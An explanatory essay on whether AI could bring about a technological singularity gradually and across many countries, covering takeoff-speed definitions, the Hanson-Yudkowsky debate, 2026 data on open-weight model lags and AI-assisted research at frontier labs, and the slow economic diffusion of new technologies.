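# Gradual, World-Wide AI Development as a Route to a Singularity

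## What is meant by a slow, world-wide route to a singularity?

A technological singularity is a transition in which society, or the growth of its economy, changes so much that earlier ways of predicting it fail. On the slow, world-wide route, people in many countries deliberately build AI systems, which improve and spread over several decades. No country or company gains a decisive lead, and the changes accumulate until forecasts made at the outset are useless. In the best-known version of a singularity, by contrast, one laboratory builds a machine more intelligent than any person, the machine improves itself, and the world is unrecognisable within days or months.

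The numbers in this illustration are invented. In the 2030s AI systems outperform most professionals at work done on a screen. Laboratories in a dozen countries sell systems of similar quality, and a technique discovered by one reaches the others within a year. Hospitals, courts and building sites change less, because licences, liability law and the time concrete takes to set have not changed. Growth in world output rises from about 3 per cent a year to 4 per cent. In the 2040s factories produce robots good enough for warehouses and later for kitchens, companies reorganise around a workforce that is mostly software, and growth reaches 6 per cent. In the 2050s AI systems design most new drugs, chips and power stations, several governments stop taxing wages because so few people earn them, and growth reaches 9 per cent. In the 2060s growth averages 13 per cent, and much of politics concerns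 questions that people in 2030 would have needed explained at length. At the old rate of 3 per cent, the economy would have grown a little more than threefold between 2030 and 2070. In this scenario it grows about twenty-one-fold, and no single year stands out as the one in which the singularity happened.

Much of the slowness comes from diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first users to everybody else. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, separates three things that forecasts often run together: what AI can do, where people have put it to work, and how far society has changed as a result. It cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. These dates are not very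 reliable. The second had moved 48 years closer since a survey only a year before, and prediction markets now put their central estimates for human-level AI in the 2030s. But rewording a question shifts such answers by ten or fifteen years, so wording alone probably does not explain the 69-year gap between the two dates. Many of the researchers seem to have expected a long wait between a capable machine and a transformed economy.

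### The four parts of the scenario

The AI in this scenario is designed, meaning that people deliberately build it. This includes trained neural networks, because people choose the data, the objective and the hardware, and decide to run the training, even though nobody sets the internal connections by hand. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) listed four possible routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that are superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. Only the first is designed AI. Copying a human brain into software, which the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) takes seriously in *The Singularity*, also falls outside this definition.

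The transition is also gradual: it takes decades and has no single decisive jump. Its opposite is what Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, called a hard takeoff, a passage through the singularity that lasts perhaps less than 100 hours and gives no obvious warning. (Takeoff is the general word for the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to transforming the world.)

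In world-wide development, AI advances in many countries and organisations at once, and none of them pulls decisively ahead. The alternative is that a single project reaches transformative AI first. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* argues that whoever did so would have complete control over the process and could skip lobbying governments. In a slow takeoff, by contrast, most of the steering has to go through public and corporate policy. Gradual and world-wide development do not have to go together, since a lone project might advance slowly for thirty years, or fifty competing projects might all take off in the same month.

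The last part of the definition is that the outcome is hard to predict. Without this part, the scenario would describe only a long economic boom. The gradual scenario has a prediction horizon, a time beyond which forecasts are no better than guesses. Vinge expected one because people cannot foresee what minds greater than their own will do. Many other large changes are easier to predict. Demographers, for example, can forecast the ageing of a population decades ahead because most of the people concerned are already alive.

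### Where the word comes from

The word "singularity" entered the subject through an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the acceleration of technology and the changes it was bringing to human life. These seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. The remark is one sentence long and does not mention thinking machines. Of all the early statements, it is the closest to the gradual scenario, because it concerns the whole of civilisation and specifies no pace.

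The statistician I. J. Good (1962) proposed a mechanism for a singularity. He imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the cost, and then a baby Newton for little more. Its makers could teach the baby Newton how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor, and the result would be "an explosive development in science". In the famous version of the argument, published three years later, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, which could design better ones again. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which AI builds better AI at an increasing pace.

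Good's argument sets no length for each round of the loop. Chalmers, who rebuilt the argument premise by premise, allowed decades for the step from human-level AI to AI beyond any human, and decades more for the step to superintelligence. Superintelligence here means AI as far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse. He called these figures conservative and thought years would also be a reasonable guess for the second step. The loop could therefore be part of the gradual scenario, provided each round has to wait for something slow, such as a new chip factory.

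Vinge combined Ulam's word with Good's mechanism. He first used "singularity" in a 1983 opinion piece, and made it famous in a 1993 essay that defined it as "a point where our models must be discarded". He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He disagreed with von Neumann, who in his view was still thinking of ordinary progress. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and he expected the change to be faster than any technical revolution so far. His reason is a good one, and anyone who defends a slow transition has to answer it. Natural selection solves problems by testing solutions on living animals. Humans test them in their heads, thousands of times faster, and in a short time have overrun a planet that evolved slowly. Machines that run such tests much faster still would leave human history behind in the same way. The answer has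 to be that progress also needs experiments, construction and consent, which will not speed up as much as thinking.

### Nine meanings

Later writers used "singularity" for so many things that some critics wanted to drop the word. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg found nine meanings in the literature and noted that many authors mix several of them. The first two columns below summarize Sandberg's list, and the third applies it to the gradual scenario.

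| Meaning | Claim | Place in the gradual scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Central |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of the next | Central |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems make themselves smarter in a strong feedback loop | Possible, if each round takes years |
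| Superintelligence | Minds beyond the human level appear | Possible, in many places and without a sudden debut |
| Prediction horizon | Present knowledge no longer allows people to foresee the future | Central |
| Phase transition | Society shifts to a new form of organisation | Central |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings both gains and instability, until a crisis | One way it could go wrong |
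| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is where it stops speeding up | Compatible |
| Infinite progress | Progress in some field becomes infinite in finite time | None |

Sandberg added two axes, scope and speed. A singularity can be local, the takeoff of one entity or a small group, or global, a broad evolution of the whole economy. Its speed can range from that of computers, through the time it takes to develop hardware, to the pace of human lives and of history. The gradual scenario is global and slow, taking somewhere between a human life and a historical era. The main alternative is local and happens at the speed of computers.

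### How a singularity can be slow

"Slow singularity" sounds like a contradiction, mostly because of the mathematics from which the word "singularity" comes. In a mathematical model of growth, a singularity is the point at which a quantity reaches infinity in finite time. Exponential growth never reaches that point, because a quantity that grows by the same percentage every year always takes the same time to double. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises as the quantity gets bigger, so each doubling takes less time than the last and infinitely many fit into a finite period. Chalmers quotes an example published in 1996 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a leading defender of the fast view. Researchers that are themselves AIs double the speed of computers in two years. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three, and computer speed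 would reach infinity after four years in total.

Nothing real becomes infinite, and hardly anyone thinks it will. Sandberg complained that people had dismissed the idea of a singularity as unphysical because they associated it with infinity. A model that reaches infinity can still describe growth well for a long time before that point. The infinity is a sign that the model has stopped applying and something else has taken over. Vinge said in 2005 that a singularity is a place where some regularity is lost, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite".

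Most of the contradiction in a slow singularity disappears if a singularity doesn't have to involve infinity, because a large change can happen slowly. In Sandberg's simplest model, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence starts far below it and rises at a steady rate, without accelerating, until it overtakes human intelligence. This could take a century and still change the world.

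Farming is the obvious precedent. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, a study of estimates of world output since prehistory, found that output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, whereas every earlier doubling had taken more than 4,000 years. The doubling between 10,000 and 4000 BC was probably a similar break from earlier growth, though the records are thin. These changes were so slow that perhaps nobody alive noticed them, but they were abrupt compared with everything before and left little of the old way of life in place.

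### Two definitions of a slow takeoff

That comparison uses a test that the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2018, which is one of two definitions of "slow" that people in this debate often confuse. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The other definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom was timing the passage from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence.

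A takeoff that Christiano calls "slow" would still be very fast by ordinary standards. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year, whereas at 3 per cent a year doubling takes about 23 years. A three-year takeoff could easily count as slow by Christiano's definition, and it would be moderate by Bostrom's.

The two definitions can also contradict each other. Suppose that AI systems somewhat short of human level spread through the economy and world output doubles between 2036 and 2040. In 2041 one system reaches human level and turns itself into a superintelligence over a weekend, and output doubles again within the following year. This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, because the four-year doubling was complete before the one-year doubling began, but a fast one by Bostrom's, because the step from human level to superintelligence took only two days. An expert's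 prediction of a slow takeoff is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear which definition the expert is using.

The mismatch can also run the other way, with years of steady technical progress appearing as a jump in the output statistics. The post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* splits the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. If the AI part starts tiny and grows much faster than the rest, it barely shows in the total until shortly before it dominates. A reply under the post works through an example in which AI can perfectly substitute for human workers and its output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of the whole economy comes when AI output goes from equal to human output to three times as large. In the four years before that, AI output rose from almost nothing to parity, which, together with ordinary growth, had already doubled the total. Tripling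 each year is therefore roughly the boundary, and anything faster fails Christiano's test. The reply adds that humans and AI together will produce more than the sum of what each produces alone, which would slow the takeoff, though by how much is disputed.

Astral Codex Ten reports a more general objection from Yudkowsky that progress can look smooth in hindsight, once people know which quantity to graph, even if it didn't look smooth to anyone at the time. That seems right, and it means that a gradual curve in some laboratory measurement is weak evidence for a gradual transition in the world.

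The illustration at the start of this section fits neither definition neatly. Its fastest doubling takes nearly six years, so it never has the four-year doubling that Christiano's wording requires, though it meets his looser version, in which an eight-year doubling precedes a two-year one. Bostrom's definition covers only the time until superintelligence arrives, whereas a gradual transition ends only when society has changed. Machines could go from human level to far beyond it in five years, and the world could still need fifty years to adapt to them.

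### Gentle singularities

Several well-known writers have described a gradual singularity. By 2005, Vinge himself allowed for a soft takeoff that would take years, with a beginning and end that people might argue over. He found this much easier to be hopeful about than a hard takeoff, and he named the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec as authors who had described it.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Reinventing humanity*, calls the singularity "a future period" in which technology changes so fast that it alters human life irreversibly. In the Kurzweil Library's text of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), growth rates remain finite but become so steep that history seems to rupture to people without enhancements. He attributes this to the "knee" of an exponential curve, but such a curve has no knee, and where it appears to bend depends on how the axes are drawn. Kurzweil expected human-level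 AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045. That gap of sixteen years is much longer than Vinge's 100 hours but much shorter than the time farming took to spread, which is why Kurzweil appears on both sides of the argument about speed. The merger is a larger departure from the gradual scenario, because Kurzweil's future involves technology becoming indistinguishable from its users as well as designed AI.

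The version most people have heard of lately comes from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started" and that the singularity "happens bit by bit". In his account, people marvel at each new ability, then get used to it, then expect it. Progress looks vertical to anyone facing forward and flat to anyone looking back, but it is "one smooth curve". This agrees with the gradual scenario, but his timetable does not. Altman expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and thought that by 2035 the world might go from solving high-energy physics one year to starting to colonise space the next. He described several self-reinforcing loops, including AI that speeds up AI research and robots that build more robots, and thought a decade of research might one day take a month. The essay's gentleness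 lies in how the change feels to those living through it. Altman also expected AI to become very cheap and easy for everyone to use. He recommended that, once the problem of making AI pursue what people want is solved, no person, company or country should hold too much of it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the essay's reassurance. His reply, *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, accused it of "trying to convince us that everything is going to be fine" when, in his view, the default was plainly otherwise.

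In July 2026 Altman went further and said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) points out in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Kurzweil's break would be unmistakable, but if the transformation begins while daily life still seems normal, any new AI capability can be taken as proof that it has begun. Defenders of a gradual singularity therefore need another test. The natural one is whether the methods that used to predict economic growth, employment or politics have stopped working, which an impressive new AI capability does not show.

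## Why might AI advance in many places at once and not in one project?

In the illustration of the years 2030 to 2070, a technique discovered in one laboratory reaches the others within a year. If that assumption is right, a laboratory that makes a discovery leads only briefly, and AI advances in many places at about the same pace. But if discoveries stay in the laboratory that made them, each one helps that laboratory make the next, and a small lead can grow until the other laboratories no longer matter.

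People who argue about this still borrow from a debate that began in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on whether an AI could "foom", meaning improve its own abilities very quickly. They debated again in person in 2011, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* collects both rounds. They were discussing hypothetical machines, but the book already contains most of the arguments people now make for and against AI advancing in many places at once.

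### Hanson's case

Hanson expected AI's development to resemble the agricultural or industrial revolution. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, different people improve different technologies over decades or centuries, and each invention provides a starting point for others, as gears did for the steam engine and the steam engine did for the railway.

The argument depends on the size of individual innovations. Hanson thinks a mind is powerful mostly because it has a great deal of knowledge and many specialized methods, with its overall design contributing only a little. No single team can find thousands of these pieces of knowledge and methods. As an invented example, suppose that a year of progress in AI consists of 1,000 improvements of equal size, and that one laboratory employs 5 per cent of the world's researchers. It finds about 50 of them. If it keeps all 50 secret while learning everyone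 else's 950, it ends the year 50 improvements ahead, or about eighteen days of progress. But if the whole year's progress comes from one improvement, the laboratory that finds it is a year ahead.

Eighteen days a year would still add up if projects could keep their secrets, but secrets tend to leak. Researchers change employers, publish papers and talk to their friends, and a product on sale shows competitors what is possible, which is often the most useful thing to know. A laboratory that makes its own chips, software tools and training data also has to be good at all three, while its rivals can buy each from the best specialist. Hanson thought the same would hold for AI systems, and that those able to share parts and knowledge would outcompete any developed in isolation.

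Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that asks investors to fund a set of tools that would improve one another, and plans to keep them to itself until it can take over much of the economy. Few investors would believe the plan. Hanson's test case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose group came close to trying it in the 1960s. The group developed the mouse, hypertext and shared on-screen editing, and used these inventions in its own work. The tools were excellent, but other companies made the money from them.

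Hanson also compared earlier jumps in growth. The first modern humans almost entirely displaced their closest relatives. Farmers displaced many hunter-gatherers, but others took up farming. When Britain industrialised, other countries bought its machines, hired its engineers and caught up within a few generations. Being first gave a smaller advantage each time, because people had become better at trading and copying.

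### Services, and machines that are slightly worse

Ten years later, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) described a distributed form of superintelligence, without a single superintelligent machine. Earlier studies had usually imagined AI as a mind pursuing goals. Drexler started instead from how people produce AI systems, through research and development, and from the services those systems provide. He called the end state Comprehensive AI Services, in which some AI service exists for almost any task, including developing new services.

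AI research consists of tasks such as proposing designs, preparing data, running training and testing the results. As AI takes over more of these tasks, progress speeds up. This is Good's feedback loop, but it runs through a whole industry of systems, and no single system has to rewrite itself. The systems of 2026 fit this picture only in part. One trained network can draft a contract, write software and translate a poem, so it is far less specialised than separate services in a market would be, though companies do run such networks as teams of agents with separate jobs. The argument also does not show that development would be world-wide, since one company could own all the services.

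Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), which proposed the four-year-doubling test, argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will probably build one that is slightly worse. If many people are trying, and the slightly worse version is nearly as useful, that version will have earned a lot of money and changed a lot of work before the better one arrives. Likewise, before any AI is excellent at improving AI, there will be one that is mediocre at it, and competitors will already be using it.

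Human evolution is the obvious counterexample. Human brains are only a few times larger than those of chimpanzees, yet humans went to the Moon. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so a large, easy improvement could go unused for a long time, whereas engineers who want useful machines would find it early. This reply is decent, but it depends on the engineers knowing where to look. It also concerns continuity more than the number of projects, since a single company could build every slightly worse version privately and show the public only the last.

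### How one project could pull away

Yudkowsky replied to the Engelbart example that the feedback loop had been too weak. A mouse and a good text editor save an inventor time but don't change the inventor's brain, whereas an AI that improves AI changes the system that does the inventing.

He compared the threshold with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. As long as each fission set off fewer than one further fission on average, adding a layer only made the pile slightly more active. When the average reached only 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes on its own. Two AI projects, one just below such a threshold and one just above it, could look almost identical from outside.

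A threshold would still not give one project a lasting lead if its rivals could copy what it learned. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky compares AI projects with countries and with species. The most advanced country doesn't pull further and further ahead of the others, even though knowledge helps people produce more knowledge, because knowledge crosses borders. A country like China could grow faster than richer ones by importing what they had already worked out. The ancestors of humans did pull further and further ahead of chimpanzees, because a gene for a better brain could not cross from one species to the other. Yudkowsky favoured the comparison with species, partly because an improvement to one AI's internal design might be useless in an AI with a different design.

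That reason is weaker now, since the leading laboratories all train large neural networks in broadly similar ways. But other barriers to copying have become more important. When AI does the research, a company with ten times the chips can run ten times as many AI researchers. Leaks should also become rarer, because a model running in the company's own data centre can't resign and take ideas to a competitor as a human researcher can, although somebody could steal it.

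A laboratory could also choose not to sell its best model. The newsletter The Rundown AI points out that laboratories can use their frontier models internally first, and the advantage could compound if those models help to build the next ones. Withholding a model also blocks one of the cheapest ways to copy it, distillation, in which developers train their own model on the answers of a stronger one.

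### What each side predicts

Both sides can accept that AI will speed up AI research. They disagree about what happens to everybody else when it does.

| | If development stays spread out | If one project pulls away |
|---|---|---|
| Time followers take to match the leader | Steady or shrinking | Growing as AI does more of the research |
| The front of the field | Several developers, often changing places | The same developer each year |
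| New techniques | Rivals reproduce them within months | Rivals cannot reproduce them |
| The best models | On sale, because a competitor would otherwise get the customers | Inside the company, doing research |

The lag between leader and followers matters most, as a simple example shows. Suppose a follower is three months behind, and AI lets the leader progress at 1.9 times the old pace. If the follower can still copy the leader, it stays three months behind, though each month now contains more progress. If it can't copy and continues at the old pace, it falls behind by another 0.9 years of old-pace progress every year. After two years, its best model matches one the leader had about thirteen months earlier. That increase in the lag would be easy to notice, at least if the leader's models were public.

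### How far behind the followers are

The easiest followers to track are developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Many of the best are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days that open-weight models took to reach scores proprietary models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives Mozilla's estimate of four months for Chinese open-weight models. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performs as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

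In these figures, the leading models do not seem to be pulling away from the rest. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag of open-weight models at around three months in October 2025, so the best of them seem to have kept up through a year of unusually fast progress. The comparison is rough because each estimate uses different tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against measuring old and new models on one set of benchmarks, since every benchmark is a product of its era. It offers more practical evidence that hardly anyone did economically valuable work with R1, the model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that caused a stir in January 2025. By August 2026, it says, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

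A constant lag in months can still be a growing gap in ability, which customers with hard problems would notice. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate, mostly in software, doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model 93 days behind the leader can handle tasks a little over half as long, and one 177 days behind can handle tasks about a third as long. If the doubling took seven months, a model 93 days behind could handle tasks almost three-quarters as long.

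No single developer leads the field. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with another Claude model, bringing Google closer to the lead than it had been since February.

Some of the companies' private measurements also point to parallel progress. Pretraining loss measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training, before it learns to act as an assistant. OpenAI published its loss trend in November 2026, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded with Anthropic's. Loss falls over time in both. Laboratories rarely share such data, so it is hard to know how much of the resemblance comes from shared ideas and how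 much from separate teams finding the same things, though either explanation would be consistent with Hanson's view.

### What the laboratories keep inside

Those lags are mostly between publicly available models, while the concentrated view is about unreleased ones. According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in October 2026, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. The rest is still a very large amount of mathematics, and until it was published, outsiders had been judging OpenAI by weaker models.

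A follower's full lag includes the time the leader holds a model back before release. If a leader uses a model internally for four months before selling it, a follower three months behind on public scores is seven months behind in the tools it can use for research. The follower may also have an unreleased model, which would narrow the gap. Nobody outside the companies can calculate the gap accurately.

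Safety gives companies another reason to restrict their best models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that early evidence suggested the company's Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities. From 7 August, researchers could run Astra only in higher-security environments. In the following week, the computing power given to experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the loss. A leading company that cannot freely use its best model therefore has plenty of other work for its chips, though that work may be less valuable.

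Secrecy about methods is harder to interpret. When the evaluation group METR studied AI research at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, the company removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This suggests that a rival could have used the information, which makes AI projects look like Yudkowsky's countries rather than his species. It also shows a company trying to stop its methods from spreading.

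### Who owns the computing power

Computing power is much more concentrated than ideas. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues working with Epoch AI, catalogues about 500 large AI computing clusters. The United States had about 75 per cent of their total performance and China about 15 per cent. Companies' share rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, while governments and universities fell behind. The catalogue covers only a minority of the world's AI computing power and probably under-represents secretive owners, but better data is unlikely to remove such a large imbalance.

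The large cloud companies rent out their chips, sometimes to laboratories that compete with their own, so several leading developers can coexist as long as the chip owners want rent more than a monopoly. But newcomers such as a university group or a mid-sized country can read the same papers as OpenAI and still lack the machines to try out the ideas. Hanson's trade between specialists does not help newcomers much if there are only a few sellers and those sellers keep the best for themselves.

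### AI that does AI research

The concentrated view depends on AI doing a substantial part of AI research, and AI has begun to do this. The most detailed figures are in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). For tasks that its researchers gave to coding agents, OpenAI estimated how long each would take a person and how often the agents finished without human intervention. The estimated success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 per cent to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours.

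Agents' success rates vary widely between kinds of work, which is why their abilities are called "jagged". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. A laboratory needs both jobs done, so people remain essential even where the average success rate is high.

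OpenAI acknowledged that changes in what researchers delegated weaken the comparison over time. If researchers learned to delegate tasks that suited the agents, success would rise without any improvement in the agents. But the growth in use is hard to explain unless researchers find the agents valuable. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that by October each researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays a day, eleven times as much as before. Running time measures activity, and some of it is surely wasted. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40 per cent of the team's headcount to keep access to frontier agents for three months.

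In interviews, OpenAI's staff still complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". They said people came up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. If that is true, it matters more than the completion rates, because choosing what to try was the part of research that seemed least likely to be automated.

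The cost of using AI favours rich laboratories. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000 a year per researcher, more than most universities could afford. Rivals that rent OpenAI's models pay list prices, which OpenAI itself does not.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of the share of the company's AI research and development that AI leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The index rose from less than 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Part of it relies on ratings by Claude, so the exact number may not be reliable.

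None of this shows that research as a whole is moving faster. The best evidence on that is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff. They estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up over the next year.

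This supports the first half of Yudkowsky's argument better than anything available in 2008. But the study was not a controlled experiment, most of the tasks had clear answers, and other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This difference may not mean that Anthropic is improving its models faster than other developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's suggestions that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

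The second half of the argument, that the leader will pull far ahead of its rivals, has much less support so far. OpenAI and Anthropic both use AI for a growing part of their research, and in October they were level. Both also sell coding agents to the public, so followers can speed up their own research with slightly older versions of the same tools, much as Christiano expected. But the followers have kept up for only one year, while the leaders were still selling their models, so there is little evidence of what would happen if the leaders stopped.

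### World-wide use without world-wide development

World-wide use of AI is poor evidence of world-wide development, although people often cite it as such. A hospital in Peru and a bank in Kenya can use a model on the day it comes out, even if neither country helped make it. People in almost every country fly, but two companies build most of the large airliners, and AI could develop the same way.

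Open-weight models fall somewhere in between. A company can download one, train it further on its own data and run it on rented machines without asking permission. Many already do something like this. By August 2026, Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments into which models split text). Cloutier and colleagues put that at twice the volume OpenAI had sold through its programming interface at the end of March. Adapting a model is a form of development, but companies that do it depend on someone else to train the next one. If Z.ai and the makers of Kimi stopped publishing their weights, thousands of businesses would keep the models they had and fall further behind every month.

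By the stricter standard, development in 2026 is spread across several organisations but not across the world. The three developers at the top of Epoch's index are American, and their closest open-weight followers are mostly Chinese. Hanson's mechanisms seem to work well between companies with enough chips, and much less well for others. In the 2030s illustration, laboratories in a dozen countries are at the front of the field, which is not yet the case. With two or three suppliers, growth could still rise gradually over decades, as in the illustration, but a government whose hospitals and courts ran on a foreign model would have to worry about losing access to it.

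## Why might fast-improving AI change the world slowly?

However many companies build the best AI, it changes the world only as far as people use it, and using it well can take much longer than building it. A laboratory discovery changes the economy in four stages, each with its own delay. At a bank that lends to small businesses, for example, the process starts when researchers train a model that can judge a loan application about as well as an experienced banker. A software company then turns the model into a product, which has to read the bank's old records, keep a log for the regulator and handle customers who lie. The bank adopts the product after reviewing its security, trying it in one branch and settling who is responsible for bad loans. Finally, the bank rebuilds lending around the product, perhaps by abolishing the application form and adjusting every customer's credit each week.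 Training the model might take a few months, but the bank might not rebuild its lending until the managers who designed the old process retire.

### What holds adoption up

A company may not adopt AI that can do its work if installing it costs too much. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) distinguishes the price of running a model, which a company pays for every task, from the one-off cost of fitting the model into the company's own systems, which outsiders can't observe. Suppose AI saves a bank $40 per application and costs $400,000 to install, so that it pays for itself after 10,000 applications. A large bank processes that many in a few weeks, but a credit union with 1,000 a year would need ten years, and the product would be obsolete long before then. Larger American firms do generally report more AI use than smaller ones.

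Adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve. A few enthusiasts start, others copy them, and growth slows as fewer people are left to persuade. In the simplest model, p is the share of eventual users who have already adopted, and it grows at a rate of k × p × (1 − p) per year, where k measures how quickly people copy one another. If k is 0.3, going from 1 to 10 per cent takes eight years, going from 10 to 90 per cent takes about fifteen, and going from 90 to 99 per cent takes another eight. Near the start, use grows by about 35 per cent a year, which looks like exponential growth, so nobody can tell from the early figures where the curve will flatten. Each stage of adoption also has its own curve, so a country where most eventual users have tried AI can still have barely begun to reorganise work around it.

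Productivity can even fall before it rises. If a firm of 100 people moves five of them from making its product to redesigning how the others work, its output per worker drops by 5 per cent. The investment is worthwhile if the redesign later lets the same 100 people make 20 per cent more, but for a year or two the firm looks less productive than a competitor that did nothing. National statistics mostly leave out this sort of investment because a better way of organising an office has no market price. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve.

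The statistics can be late too. Mary Daly, who heads the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, recalls in *The AI Moment?* (2026) that official data in 1995 and 1996 gave no sign that computers were raising American productivity. Later revisions showed that growth had begun to speed up before 1995. Alan Greenspan, then head of the Federal Reserve, had guessed this from what companies told him about their warehouses and lorries.

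### Electric motors in steam-age factories

The economic historian Paul David gave the standard example of a slow rebuilding in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). People were asking why computers had done so little for productivity, and David looked for an answer in American factories around 1900.

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned a long shaft under the ceiling. Belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand near the shaft, and a fault in it could stop a whole floor. The first owners who bought electric motors often replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel, but the larger gains came from unit drive, in which each machine has its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up light single-storey buildings, and repair one machine while the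 rest kept running.

Thomas Edison had commercial electric lighting in 1879, and alternating-current motors followed in the 1880s. Yet in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly another two decades to reach half. Manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s, and David attributed about half of the speed-up to the motors. Many owners had good reason to wait, because their steam plants still worked, grid power was expensive at first, and few architects or engineers knew how to design a factory without shafts.

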